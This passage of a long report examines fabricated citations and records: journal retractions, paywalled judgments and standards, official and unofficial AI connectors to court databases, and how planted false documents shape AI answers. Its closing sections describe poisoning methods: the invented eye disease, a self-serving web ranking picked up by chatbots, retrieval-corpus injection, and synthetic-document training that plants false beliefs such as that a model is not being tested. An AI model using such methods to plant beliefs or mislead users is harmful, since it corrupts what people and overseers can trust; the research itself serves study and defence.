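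Researchers keep relying on retracted papers even when the retractions are well publicized. In 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each retracted a famous COVID-19 paper because nobody could verify the data. *Science* later looked at 200 papers that cited the retracted work and found that more than half relied on it without mentioning the retractions.

The correction of *Varghese* worked much better than the corrections of these papers, perhaps because nobody had relied on the case before the judge exposed it. A retracted paper has often collected years of approving citations, and authors copy references from those earlier papers without reading the original. If so, speed matters more than the wording of the notice. Castel exposed the forgery within four months, when it had had little time to spread, whereas a journal that takes three years also has to correct the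 literature that cites the paper.

### Fake references in otherwise sound papers

Journals can retract a paper whose findings are unreliable, but they have no standard way to correct one that reports a sound experiment and cites a work that doesn't exist. This probably helps explain why publishers had left nearly all the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit unchanged, though many may not have known about the false citations.

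How a journal responds to a fake reference should depend on what the reference supports. If it is one of several sources for a familiar point, the journal can publish a correction that removes it. If a claim rests on it alone, the authors have to find real evidence or withdraw the claim. The surgical paper whose references were mostly fake needs to be retracted, because nobody can have read the literature it claims to summarise. If a paper looks like a paper mill's work, the research needs to be investigated as well.

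Letting authors quietly replace a fake reference with a real one would be a mistake. It treats the error as a faulty citation of a real source, an argument the High Court rejected in *Ayinde*. The original claim had no source behind it, and readers deserve to know that the authors looked for one afterwards. A correction should therefore state that the first reference did not exist and that the authors have read its replacement.

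A fake reference needs to be corrected in every copy of the article's reference list. Publishers send the list to Crossref, PubMed Central has a copy, and citation indexes build their own. If the publisher corrects only its web page, the other copies will still cite the fake work, and an index that lists non-existent works because others cite them will keep listing it.

The workload would be manageable. The audit found 2,810 affected papers in a little over three years, while journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023 alone. Even if the true number is several times higher, most cases would need only a short correction, which the publisher could ask the authors to write.

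### What a good withdrawal notice contains

A retracted record must keep its identifier. If a journal deletes a retracted paper and its DOI stops working, a reader who follows an old citation can't tell whether the paper was withdrawn or never existed. The retraction notice should have its own identifier, and the paper and the notice should link to each other.

The notice should also give the date and the reason. The date lets readers work out whether someone who cited the record could have known about the problem. The reason lets them judge what else to distrust, since an honest mistake in one table has different implications from invented data. The State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials* reproduces the order the California court issued when it changed its opinion in the dog case, eight days after releasing it. The order gave the date of the original, the page and footnote,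 and the text to add, under a heading stating that the judgment had not changed. Readers can use it to reconstruct exactly what the earlier version contained, which they could not do with the docket entry for Wingate's order.

The old text should remain available, marked on every page and in the text itself, because a watermark can disappear when software extracts the words. But a journal may have to remove a paper that identifies a patient or could endanger someone's health, and a court may have to seal a name. Even then, the title, identifier and notice can usually stay.

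Finally, the notice needs a status that software can read. Papers already have one in Crossref's records, which lets Zotero warn people about retracted work and could let AI developers screen it out. But that status applies to the whole paper, and Crossref has no equivalent for a single fake reference. Courts mostly publish corrections as ordinary prose. The National Archives already publishes English judgments in a format that labels each part of the text, so it could add a label for a citation the judge found to be false, and include the judge's reason. Lexis's four categories would be a good starting point, though they currently belong to one company's subscription service.

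## Free access to the authentic text, for people and for AI systems

Only subscribers see the labels that Lexis puts on invented citations, and much of the genuine text needed to check a citation is also behind a paywall, while forgeries are usually free. Advocates of open access conclude that forgeries survive longest where the authentic record costs money to see, since few people will pay just to settle a doubt. The argument also applies to AI systems, because a model that searches the web can read many blog posts about a technical standard, accurate or not, but can seldom read the standard itself.

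### Fabrication in fields with free indexes

Free access alone has not kept fabricated citations out of legal cases or scientific papers. Most of the people responsible could have checked their citations for free and didn't. English judgments have been free online for over two decades, first through the charity BAILII and since 2022 through Find Case Law, yet Lee's list of British cases still reached 100. Harber could have looked up her nine invented decisions for free. Anyone can also confirm a scientific paper's title for free in PubMed, Crossref or OpenAlex, but fabricated references have spread through all four archives that Zhao and colleagues studied. SSRN, which had the highest rate, lets readers download most of its papers for free.

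Price played a part in *Mata v. Avianca*. The law firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its cheaper subscription covered few federal cases. When the lawyer couldn't find the fabricated case *Varghese*, he assumed it was a real case he couldn't access. He would have had less excuse with full access, although he could also have asked the appeals court about it.

Price matters more for errors that can be found only by reading the full text, such as altered quotations. Checking a page reference often requires a commercial publisher's edition, which is why GPT-5 missed most of the wrong page references in LePhantomCite. Free access probably wouldn't stop many people from passing on invented references, but it would make the subtler errors much cheaper for opponents, judges and software to catch.

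### What a judgment costs to read

PACER is the US federal courts' online system for dockets and filings. It charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 per document, and waives the fees for anyone who owes $30 or less in a quarter, according to Vaquill's *CourtListener MCP Server* (2026). Someone who opens ten $3 documents in a quarter therefore pays nothing, but opening an eleventh makes the full $33 due.

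PACER charges for briefs, exhibits and docket sheets but not for judges' opinions, so its fees rarely stop anyone from checking a federal precedent. People need the paid documents to find out what the parties told the court. The public could still read Wingate's withdrawn order, for instance, only because the state's lawyers had filed it as an exhibit. Free Law Project offers a browser extension that copies whatever its users buy on PACER into a free archive.

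In the mid-2010s, PACER fees brought in about $145 million a year. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the judiciary had spent some of the money on things the law didn't allow the fees to cover, and the government later settled for $125 million.

The main services differ as much in what they allow software to do as in price:

| Service | Price to read | What it holds | Automated use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
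| PACER | 10 cents a page, but opinions are free | US federal dockets and filings | Programs pay the same fees as people |
| CourtListener | Free | Over nine million decisions from more than 2,000 US courts, and donated PACER documents | Up to 125 requests a day with a free account, more for paying members |
| Westlaw and Lexis | Subscription, often $100 to several hundred dollars a month for a lawyer working alone | State and federal decisions, including many that no free site has, with editors' notes | Contracts generally forbid bulk copying |
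| Find Case Law | Free | Most digital English judgments since the early 2000s | Free reuse, but analysing judgments in bulk needs a separate licence, also free |
| CanLII | Free | Canadian decisions and legislation | No bulk copying. Its query interface returns details of a case but not the text |

CanLII is a nonprofit that Canada's law societies fund from lawyers' dues. Its interface lets a program confirm that a Canadian case exists, which would catch an invented case like *El Gendi*, but doesn't provide the text needed to check quotations like those in *Al-Haroun*. CanLII has reason to limit access to the text. In November 2024 it sued Caseway, which sells a legal chatbot, for allegedly copying about 3.5 million of its records. Caseway's founder replied that court decisions are public documents.

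The English arrangement seems the best of these for catching forgeries, because the developer of a citation checker can get permission to process the full text without paying. The National Archives can also refuse a project that would harm people named in the judgments.

### Why standards cost money

Standards bodies usually don't pay the experts who write their standards, but they do have to pay the staff who organise the committees, edit the drafts and run the catalogue. Most cover these costs by selling the documents. A single ISO standard commonly costs between 50 and 250 Swiss francs. ASTM International, an American body whose standards cover materials such as steel and aluminium, gets roughly 70% of its revenue from sales, according to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules that UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026). The American Welding Society also says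 that sales fund its work, in a statement on ASME's *SDOs, Experts Agree*.

Legislators often write a standard into law by citing its name without printing its text. This saves them work and draws on expertise they lack, but a builder can then break a rule they could not have read without paying. Misquotations of the rule are also hard to expose, because anyone who doubts one has to buy the document.

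### Toys, cigarettes and the EU's top court

Carl Malamud, an American campaigner, runs Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal texts. In 2018 it and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four *harmonised standards*, three of them on the safety of toys. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a product that meets one complies with the corresponding EU law. The Commission refused to release the four standards because of copyright. A lower EU court agreed, but on 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in case C-588/21 P.

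*Copyright and Standards* (Zhou, Tissing and van den Oetelaar, 2025) sets out the court's reasoning. The Commission initiates harmonised standards, helps to pay for them and approves them. Once it publishes a reference to a standard in the *Official Journal*, the standard has legal effects, and a manufacturer may find it difficult or impossible to prove compliance in any other way. The standard is therefore part of EU law. People must be able to read the law that binds them, and this public interest overrode the standards bodies' commercial interest in keeping the text private. The court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards.

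That omission left room for a narrow reading. The applicants had asked for particular documents, so a standards body can argue that the ruling only obliges the Commission to answer requests. Zhou and colleagues argue that the ruling's reasoning implies a duty to publish, and I think they are right about the reasoning. The difference matters a great deal for catching forgeries, because few people who doubt a quotation will file a request and wait.

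Only a small share of these standards is free so far. In 2025, the Dutch standards body let readers view a few hundred of an estimated 5,000 for free. *The end of the "paywall" for standards?*, published by the German occupational safety body KAN, gives more exact figures for early 2026. The two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had 24,982 standards, of which 3,614 were harmonised. DIN, the German member, offered 446 of the harmonised standards for free, or about 12%. Readers can view them on screen but have to pay to download or print them.

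Researchers could use these figures to test the price argument. If paywalls make errors harder to catch, misquotation should be more common for the 3,168 harmonised standards that DIN still sells than for the 446 that are free. The comparison would need to account for the free standards possibly being the best known, but nobody seems to have tried it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 21 April 2026, in case C-155/24. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted regulators to take filter cigarettes off the market. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods, which the EU never published. The foundation objected that the ISO method takes too little account of how smokers partly block the filter. In *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026),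 the court ruled that people must have access to such standards, and that this access must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The EU must pay for the access, according to the court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). But the foundation lost its main point, because it had already seen the ISO texts and so couldn't insist on a different method.

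CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment as confirmation of their current approach, because the court again left copyright alone. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* (2026) reports that they believe access on request and through national platforms is enough. A platform with an eighth of the harmonised standards does not seem to provide "general" access.

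ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, had sued the Commission in December 2024 to protect their own texts. They complained that it had failed to consult them and had not assessed separately whether the public interest required it to disclose international standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). The cigarette ruling makes it harder to defend a sharp distinction between international and European standards, at least where an EU law names the standard.

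In October 2026 the Commission proposed to write the rulings into legislation and create dedicated repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The new regulation would replace the one that has governed European standards since 2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree to it.

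### Who pays instead

Kanevskaia (2025), in *Is It Really All about the Money?*, expects the 2024 ruling to have profound consequences for standards bodies that depend on sales. So far it has had little financial effect on DIN, partly because DIN offers so little for free. Only 14% of European standards are harmonised, so a body could give all of those away and still sell the rest, though it might lose some of its best sellers.

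KAN describes several ways to replace the income from selling standards. Slovenia now uses tax money to make harmonised standards free. The British, French and Spanish standards bodies earn most of their money from certification and training. DIN has stayed out of certification to remain neutral between the companies that write standards, and it asks ministries or trade associations to sponsor free access to particular standards. DIN is also developing an assistant, based on Google's Gemini, that answers questions about standards and names the relevant clauses.

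The assistant would give DIN something to sell once the text is free, but its answers would also need to be checked. A user who asks about concrete pipes and gets an answer with a clause number still needs to read the clause. If the text stays behind a paywall, people who read that user's report without paying for access can't check the answer.

### American courts and the edition that counts

In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state can't claim copyright in the official annotations to its laws. The ruling covers work that officials produce as part of their duties, so it doesn't settle the status of standards that private bodies write. Courts have dealt with those standards through *fair use*, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post standards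 that governments had adopted into law.

On 7 April 2026 another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about UpCodes, a company that had put ten ASTM standards online. All ten are incorporated in a model building code that Philadelphia and other places use as law. The court reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to tell an industry about good practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is. It found copying the whole text reasonable because people need to read all of it to comply with the law, and even the non-mandatory parts help them understand the requirements. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the judges couldn't tell how much ASTM would lose, because nobody had shown what share of its income comes from standards in legal use.

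KAN overstates the ruling by describing it as though such standards largely lose their copyright. The judges only refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down while the lawsuit continues, and they accepted that heavy losses could harm the public by leaving ASTM unable to write new standards.

ASTM has since updated nine of the ten, but UpCodes still shows the older editions because the building code refers to them. Readers need the old edition to know the law and the new one to know current good practice, so they can't properly check a citation that omits the year. Sites like UpCodes are also third parties, so a reader who finds a surprising clause there has to trust that the site copied it correctly or pay ASTM for the original.

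In March 2026 four senators reintroduced the Pro Codes Act, which would let a standard keep its copyright after a government adopts it, as long as people can read it free on a public website (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cornyn, colleagues introduce Pro Codes Act*, 2026). Earlier versions failed in several Congresses, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026). Opponents include the welding society, which fears that free access would destroy its sales, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which predicts clumsy websites with restrictive terms that people with impaired vision often couldn't use (EFF, 2026).

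The bill would help people more than software, because a judge or an engineer could check a quotation even on a clumsy official page. A standards body could help software without releasing its text by letting anyone submit a clause number and a quotation, and saying only whether the words match. Requiring quotations to be at least a full sentence would stop people from reconstructing the document one guessed word at a time.

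### What a free catalogue entry can confirm

ISO's online catalogue is free, and so are previews that typically include the contents list, scope and definitions. Suppose a consultant writes in a report that ISO 15489-1:2016, the standard on managing records, requires companies to keep emails for seven years. A reader can confirm from the catalogue that the standard exists and dates from 2016, but needs the full text to see that the claim is false, because the standard lets each organisation decide how long to keep emails.

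| Question | Free entry or preview | Full text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this standard exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the number, title and year match? | Yes | Yes |
| Has a newer edition replaced it? | Yes | Not reliably |
| Does it cover this subject? | Usually | Yes |
| Does a clause contain these words? | Rarely | Yes |
| Does this product meet the standard? | No | No |

Answering the last question requires a *certificate of conformity*, a document in which a manufacturer or testing organisation states that a product meets a standard or design. These certificates attract forgers because a buyer often sees nothing else. Between 2019 and 2023 a London company, AOG Technics, sold thousands of aircraft engine parts with forged certificates. Staff at the Portuguese airline TAP became suspicious of a part that looked older than its paperwork indicated, and the manufacturer confirmed that the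 document was forged. Airlines around the world then had to search their engines for AOG's parts. The company's director pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025.

TAP exposed those certificates by asking the supposed issuer. Buying the relevant standard wouldn't have exposed them, since their technical references were plausible. Many certifiers now have a free online register where a buyer can enter a certificate's number and compare the holder, the product and the date. Checking the number alone isn't enough because a forger can copy it from a genuine certificate, just as *El Gendi* carried another case's citation. The EU also has a free list of the organisations it has approved as testers, with the kinds of product each may certify. The list helped buyers in 2020, when many masks arrived with certificates from organisations that had no authority to approve protective equipment.

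An authentic certificate can still contain false information. In 2017 Kobe Steel, a Japanese metals company, admitted that its staff had falsified inspection data for products shipped to hundreds of customers. A register lookup would have confirmed those certificates as genuine.

### Official connectors for AI systems

To check a registry, a language model needs a way to query it. Since late 2024 many developers have used the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that lets any compatible AI assistant send requests to an outside database in the same format. The software that handles these requests for the database is an MCP server, which users often call a connector.

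In January 2026, the US Government Publishing Office (GPO) opened a public preview of an MCP server that gives AI assistants access to the documents on GovInfo, its website, according to infoDOCKET's *US Government Publishing (GPO) Office Begins Public Preview of the GovInfo MCP* (2026). GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* explains that the first version offers only basic search and retrieval, and that the website, the older programming interface and the new server all use the same data. Any two models that send the same request get the same reply, so any difference in their answers comes from the models. GPO built the server partly because demand was growing and partly to avoid favouring one AI product, according to beSpacific's *How Congress Is Wiring Its Data for the AI Era*.

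Free Law Project launched a connector for CourtListener on 12 May 2026. It gives AI assistants access to CourtListener's resources, including court opinions, donated PACER documents, recordings of oral arguments, judges' financial disclosures and a citation checker (O'Diah, *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's*). The connector now works with Claude, ChatGPT and Google's legal product, which added it in August (Free Law Project, *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*, 2026). CourtListener does not include regulations, so someone checking a brief that cites both cases and regulations needs a second source such as GovInfo.

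### From a question to a cited document

Suppose a lawyer receives a brief that cites 410 U.S. 113 for a constitutional right to abortion, and asks an assistant to verify it. Vaquill's guide describes the tools involved:

1. The lawyer has already added the connector and signed in with a CourtListener account. The server has sent the assistant a list of its tools, with a description of each.
2. The model picks the tool for analysing citations and writes a request that contains "410 U.S. 113". The assistant's software sends it.
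3. The server looks up the citation and returns the name *Roe v. Wade*, the court, the date of 22 January 1973 and the status "good".
4. The model sends a second request, with the record's identifier, for the text of the opinion.
5. The model writes an answer from that text and links to the opinion on CourtListener.
6. The lawyer opens the link and reads the passage.

"Good" in the third step means only that the citation matches a case. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, so a lawyer who took the status to mean that the case still stands would rely on an overruled case. Free Law Project is building a free tool that shows whether a case still stands. Until it is ready, the assistant has to search for later cases that cite *Roe* and read them, and the lawyer has to check that it did.

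The model may also skip the tools and answer from memory just as confidently, so the lawyer should check that the assistant's log shows a request. Or it may fetch the right opinion and misdescribe it. In 2024, researchers at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer, and found that the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their responses, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Models have improved greatly since then, but GPT-5, with tools for searching and reading cases, still missed 16% of the misstated rulings in LePhantomCite. Retrieval prevents most invented cases but leaves a smaller number of errors about what real cases contain.

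The lawyer can make only a few such checks for free, because a free account allows 5 requests a minute, 50 an hour and 125 a day. For a brief with 45 citations, one request could check whether they all exist. If opening each opinion took one more, the whole job would need 46 requests, take about nine minutes and use nearly all of the hour's allowance. Members get 300 requests a day for $10 a month, or 1,400 for $100. Free Law Project lowered the free limits five days before the launch but later doubled most users' limits for a month, according to its *Double API Access to CourtListener* (2026).

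A GovInfo reader who wants proof of authenticity also has to open the signed PDF, because GPO's signature doesn't cover the text that an AI assistant extracts.

### Unofficial connectors with the same names

Anyone can write a connector to a public database, and many people have. Vinkius' *GovInfo (GPO Legislative Docs) MCP Server with 6 Tools for Claude, Cursor* advertises a subscription product that passes requests through the company's own system. Glama's *GovInfo API MCP Server* is a separate connector whose developer states that it isn't the government's and points to the official server. A connector called *Court Records MCP* charges one cent per request for data that CourtListener provides for free.

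These products may well be honest, and some are useful. One unofficial CourtListener connector on Glama adds federal regulations, which Free Law Project's official connector lacks, and recommends the official one to people who want the widest CourtListener coverage. But whoever runs a connector can change, omit or invent material before it reaches the assistant. A user who sees "GovInfo" beside an answer may trust the familiar name, as readers of a hijacked journal do, and has no easy way to tell that another company handled the material.

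Confidentiality is a separate risk, since a lawyer's requests can reveal what a client is worried about. Vinkius promises that its system logs every response and that it stores nothing, but these promises are hard to reconcile.

The best defence is to start from the registry's own website and follow its link to the connector. Free Law Project's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server for Agentic Access* gives the official address and instructions for each assistant. Directories help if they name the operator; Anthropic's *CourtListener*, for example, states that Free Law Project built and runs the connector. Registries could also sign each reply so that an assistant could detect changes by an intermediary. For GovInfo and CourtListener, signing would require only a small file with each document.

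### Names in judgments

Court records contain addresses, bank details and medical histories. O'Diah warns users to handle them carefully even though they are public. The Federal Judicial Center, the US courts' research body, searched nearly 10 million documents filed over two months in 2009 and found about 2,900 with complete Social Security numbers.

Free access makes personal details in judgments easier to find, and the harm grows when a search for someone's name brings up the judgment. BAILII and CanLII therefore ask search engines not to index the decisions they publish. A Romanian website called Globe24h copied Canadian decisions, let Google index them and charged people who wanted their cases removed quickly. In 2017 Canada's Federal Court ordered its operator to take the decisions down and pay one of those people 5,000 Canadian dollars.

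An AI assistant with access to millions of dockets could collect everything in them about a person in minutes. Registries can reduce this risk without obstructing verification, because checking a citation requires a case number, not a search by name. They could keep citation lookups open to all software and put tighter limits on bulk searches by name.

### Crawlers and closed repositories

Programs that collect text for AI companies now put a heavy load on free collections. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that its servers don't keep ready. In a survey that spring by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, over 90% of the 66 repositories of research papers that responded had experienced aggressive bots, usually more than once a week,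 and many had suffered slowdowns or outages.

Official connectors and bulk files cost a registry much less than crawlers do. An assistant can request a single judgment, and a company that needs the whole collection can download it once. Request limits also make a connector impractical for mass copying. At 125 requests a day, opening CourtListener's nine million decisions one at a time would take 197 years. Free Law Project sells bulk data and copies of its database to organisations that need everything, so its heaviest users help fund it.

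Many repositories can't afford to build such services. Some have blocked whole ranges of internet addresses, and others make every visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before opening a page. These measures also shut out citation checkers, researchers' own scripts and some people with old computers. Fake journals have no reason to block crawlers, so their articles stay easy to collect while genuine papers become harder to reach.

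## How fabricated records change what AI systems say

Fake articles that crawlers collect can reach an AI system's answers through retrieval or through training. A single page has far more influence through retrieval.

If a search returns five pages, one fake page makes up a fifth of the results the model reads before it answers. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A fake page of 500 tokens would have made up only one part in 30 billion of that training data.

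Fabricated pages also affect answers faster through retrieval than through training, and the effect is easier to undo. A page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, and it stops affecting them when it disappears. In training, a page has no effect until the developer releases a model trained on it, and deleting the page later doesn't remove what the model learned.

### An invented eye disease

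In spring 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. She named it *bixonimania* and described it as a darkening of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. The name should have made doctors suspicious, because "-mania" is a psychiatric term. Her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium, the first on 16 March, and two papers on a preprint server, on 26 April and 6 May.

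The papers about the invented disease contained several clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university and its city don't exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

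In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, a made-up disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of the chatbots' answers were responses to the name, and others to a description of the symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the disease came up only after the chatbot had ruled out conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies and the user had mentioned screens. A chatbot can make up a description of a disease from its name alone, but the name "bixonimania" doesn't hint at blue light, so that detail almost certainly came from the planted text.

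The disease then entered the medical literature. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients at an Indian hospital with dark circles under their eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM). Patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens, and the dermatologists wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". Looking up their source wouldn't have exposed it, because the preprint existed and had a working DOI, but anyone who opened it would have seen that it was a joke.

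The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it and only after *Nature* had asked about it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the editors lost confidence in the work because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. The sentence about bixonimania was incidental to a study of real patients, so a correction might have been enough if that had been the only bad reference, but three bad references gave more reason to doubt how the authors had written the rest.

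Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing chatbots' answers from before and after November 2024.

### Which route the disease took

Osmanovic Thunström expected her posts to reach the models through Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that many developers use to train their models. She thought a few posts would be too few to have any effect, and was surprised when the chatbots picked them up immediately.

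The chatbots described the disease in April, less than seven weeks after the first post, which suggests that they retrieved it from the web rather than learned it in training. Training would have required Common Crawl to capture the post and a developer to download and filter the archive, then train, test and release a model. That normally takes many months. The version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in April 2024 had training data that ended in December 2023. Copilot searched the web as it answered, and the other chatbots could do so too.

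The fake preprints may have influenced chatbots less at first than most accounts suggest. Tangermann writes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that chatbots began treating the invented disease as real within weeks of the team uploading the preprints. But the first preprint went online on 26 April, so any chatbot answers about the disease before then must have come from the blog posts.

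By 2026 training could also have played a part, since two years is long enough for the posts, the preprints and the *Cureus* article to enter several training corpora. In March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably made up, and a few days later it described the disease as real. Companies rarely retrain a model within days, so the most likely explanations for the change are different search results or the randomness in how a model generates text. Asking the same question many times with search on and then off would have separated the effect of search from that of training. It is too late to run that test on bixonimania, because several chatbots began to give correct answers after *Nature* published its story in April, and the web now has many pages about the hoax.

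### How little it takes to influence a search

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, describes a simpler test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his own little-read website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at competitive hot dog eating, with himself first. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact, too soon for them to have learned it through training.

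Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* then published an article that ranked herself first, but it didn't work. Germain attributes this to the several pages that mentioned his ranking by then, including his own BBC story, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can help keep it at the top of the results. That is a guess based on one failed attempt, but it supports the Australian judges who leave fake citations out of their rulings.

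Controlled experiments have also found that a few false documents are enough to change a model's answers. In 2024 Wei Zou and colleagues added false texts to a collection of millions of documents that a model searched to answer questions. Five texts per question made the model give the false answer about 90% of the time. The texts were written to match the questions closely, so this result is closer to a worst case than to the likely effect of an accidental fake.

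Germain succeeded partly because nobody else had written about the subject. Fabricated references have the same advantage, because a web search for a newly invented case will return nothing or only the forger's pages. Genuine records are better protected, since a false claim about a famous judgment has to compete with the official text and thousands of accurate pages.

Some businesses already exploit this. Germain cites a study of questions about the best product of some kind. In roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a list in which a company ranked its own product first. He also found health answers that relied on a fake study a company had put online. The links beside such answers let readers catch the problem, but he says few people click them.

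### Teaching a model a false fact

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to act as if a false claim were true, for instance that nobody is testing it, so they can see how it behaves. Their experiments are the best evidence of how training on false documents changes a model.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.3 70B, a finished model from Meta, and chose 24 false facts. For each one, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, papers and textbook passages, as if the fact were true. The researchers then trained Llama further on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the fact in the prompt and editing the model's internal numbers.

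They call the result "belief", by which they mean only that the model behaves as though the fact is true. They tested it in three ways:

- **Use.** One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked for smart-oven software, for safety rules in commercial bakeries and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether the wrong temperature affected the answers.
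- **Pressure.** They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
- **Internal activity.** They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to distinguish true from false statements by the model's internal activity, and checked how the probes classified the planted fact.

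Only training on documents did well on all three for most facts. Stating the fact in the prompt made the model use it, but the model often gave it up under pressure. Direct editing did badly throughout. How well training worked depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Type of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold. Even strict probes could not tell these facts from true ones |
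| An earlier event, told wrongly | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Took hold. Strict probes missed three out of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Took hold in most tests, but strict probes could detect it |
| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Unreliable |

The researchers ran the strict probes on a smaller model, and a model does not necessarily reject a planted fact that a probe can detect. In the gravity example, "unreliable" means that the model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated it.

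Plausible facts usually took hold after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Obvious falsehoods benefited from more.

Fabricated judgments and papers resemble the facts that AI systems adopted most easily. They are plausible and obscure, and usually nothing else in the corpus contradicts them.

### Why recognising a fake doesn't help

A model that can recognise a fake document may still learn from it. Slocum and colleagues' first documents were obviously synthetic, with text such as "[Name Here]" where a name should have been. Making the documents look more realistic improved the results much less than making them consistent with one another and more direct about the false fact. The method also worked on models that already had information about the method. Training adjusts a model to predict whatever text it receives, without checking whether the text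 is genuine. A chatbot that would recognise the bixonimania papers as a joke if a user pasted them in could therefore still learn from them in training to treat the disease as real.

Telling the model after training that it had just learned something false, and asking it to reason from first principles, also lowered belief only slightly. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, more reasoning did not consistently help. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones, and among the GPT-4.1 models the largest adopted the false facts most strongly. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is therefore a poor way to find a false fact that it learned in training.

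The results were about the same whether the researchers attributed the documents' claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. An earlier study by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested that models learn to rely more on sources that look trustworthy, so the question isn't settled. If Slocum and colleagues' result holds in ordinary training, a judgment in an official database has about as much influence on a model as a blog post that misquotes it, unless the developer deliberately gives the judgment more.

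These document counts don't apply directly to the web. In the experiment, half of the extra training text was about a single fact, and all of the extra text came at the end of the model's training. When a developer trains a model on the web, any false documents are scattered among trillions of other tokens. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents in a training corpus that were relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. The language model BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten relevant documents, and over 55% of those with around 10,000. A model seldom learns a fact, whether true or false, from a single document.

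### False facts in the prompt

A model that gets a false fact from its prompt can at least tell the user where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, showed that training can make a model less likely to do this. They wanted a model that would accept any statement a researcher put in a marked part of its prompt, so that they would not have to train a new model for each false fact. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in the marked part, and then tested it on new facts.

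The original model stated a new false fact as its own knowledge on only 9% of simple questions. That rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a false fact, it nearly always attributed it to the prompt. The trained model invented supporting details and described the truth as outdated.

The effect was weaker than that of training on each fact separately. The model gave up the facts more readily when a user pushed back, and it still tended not to accept obvious falsehoods. It also kept citing the prompt as its source for events after its training data ended, probably because it had no information of its own about them. This suggests that a chatbot is more likely to name its source for a new judgment or paper than for a false claim about something familiar.

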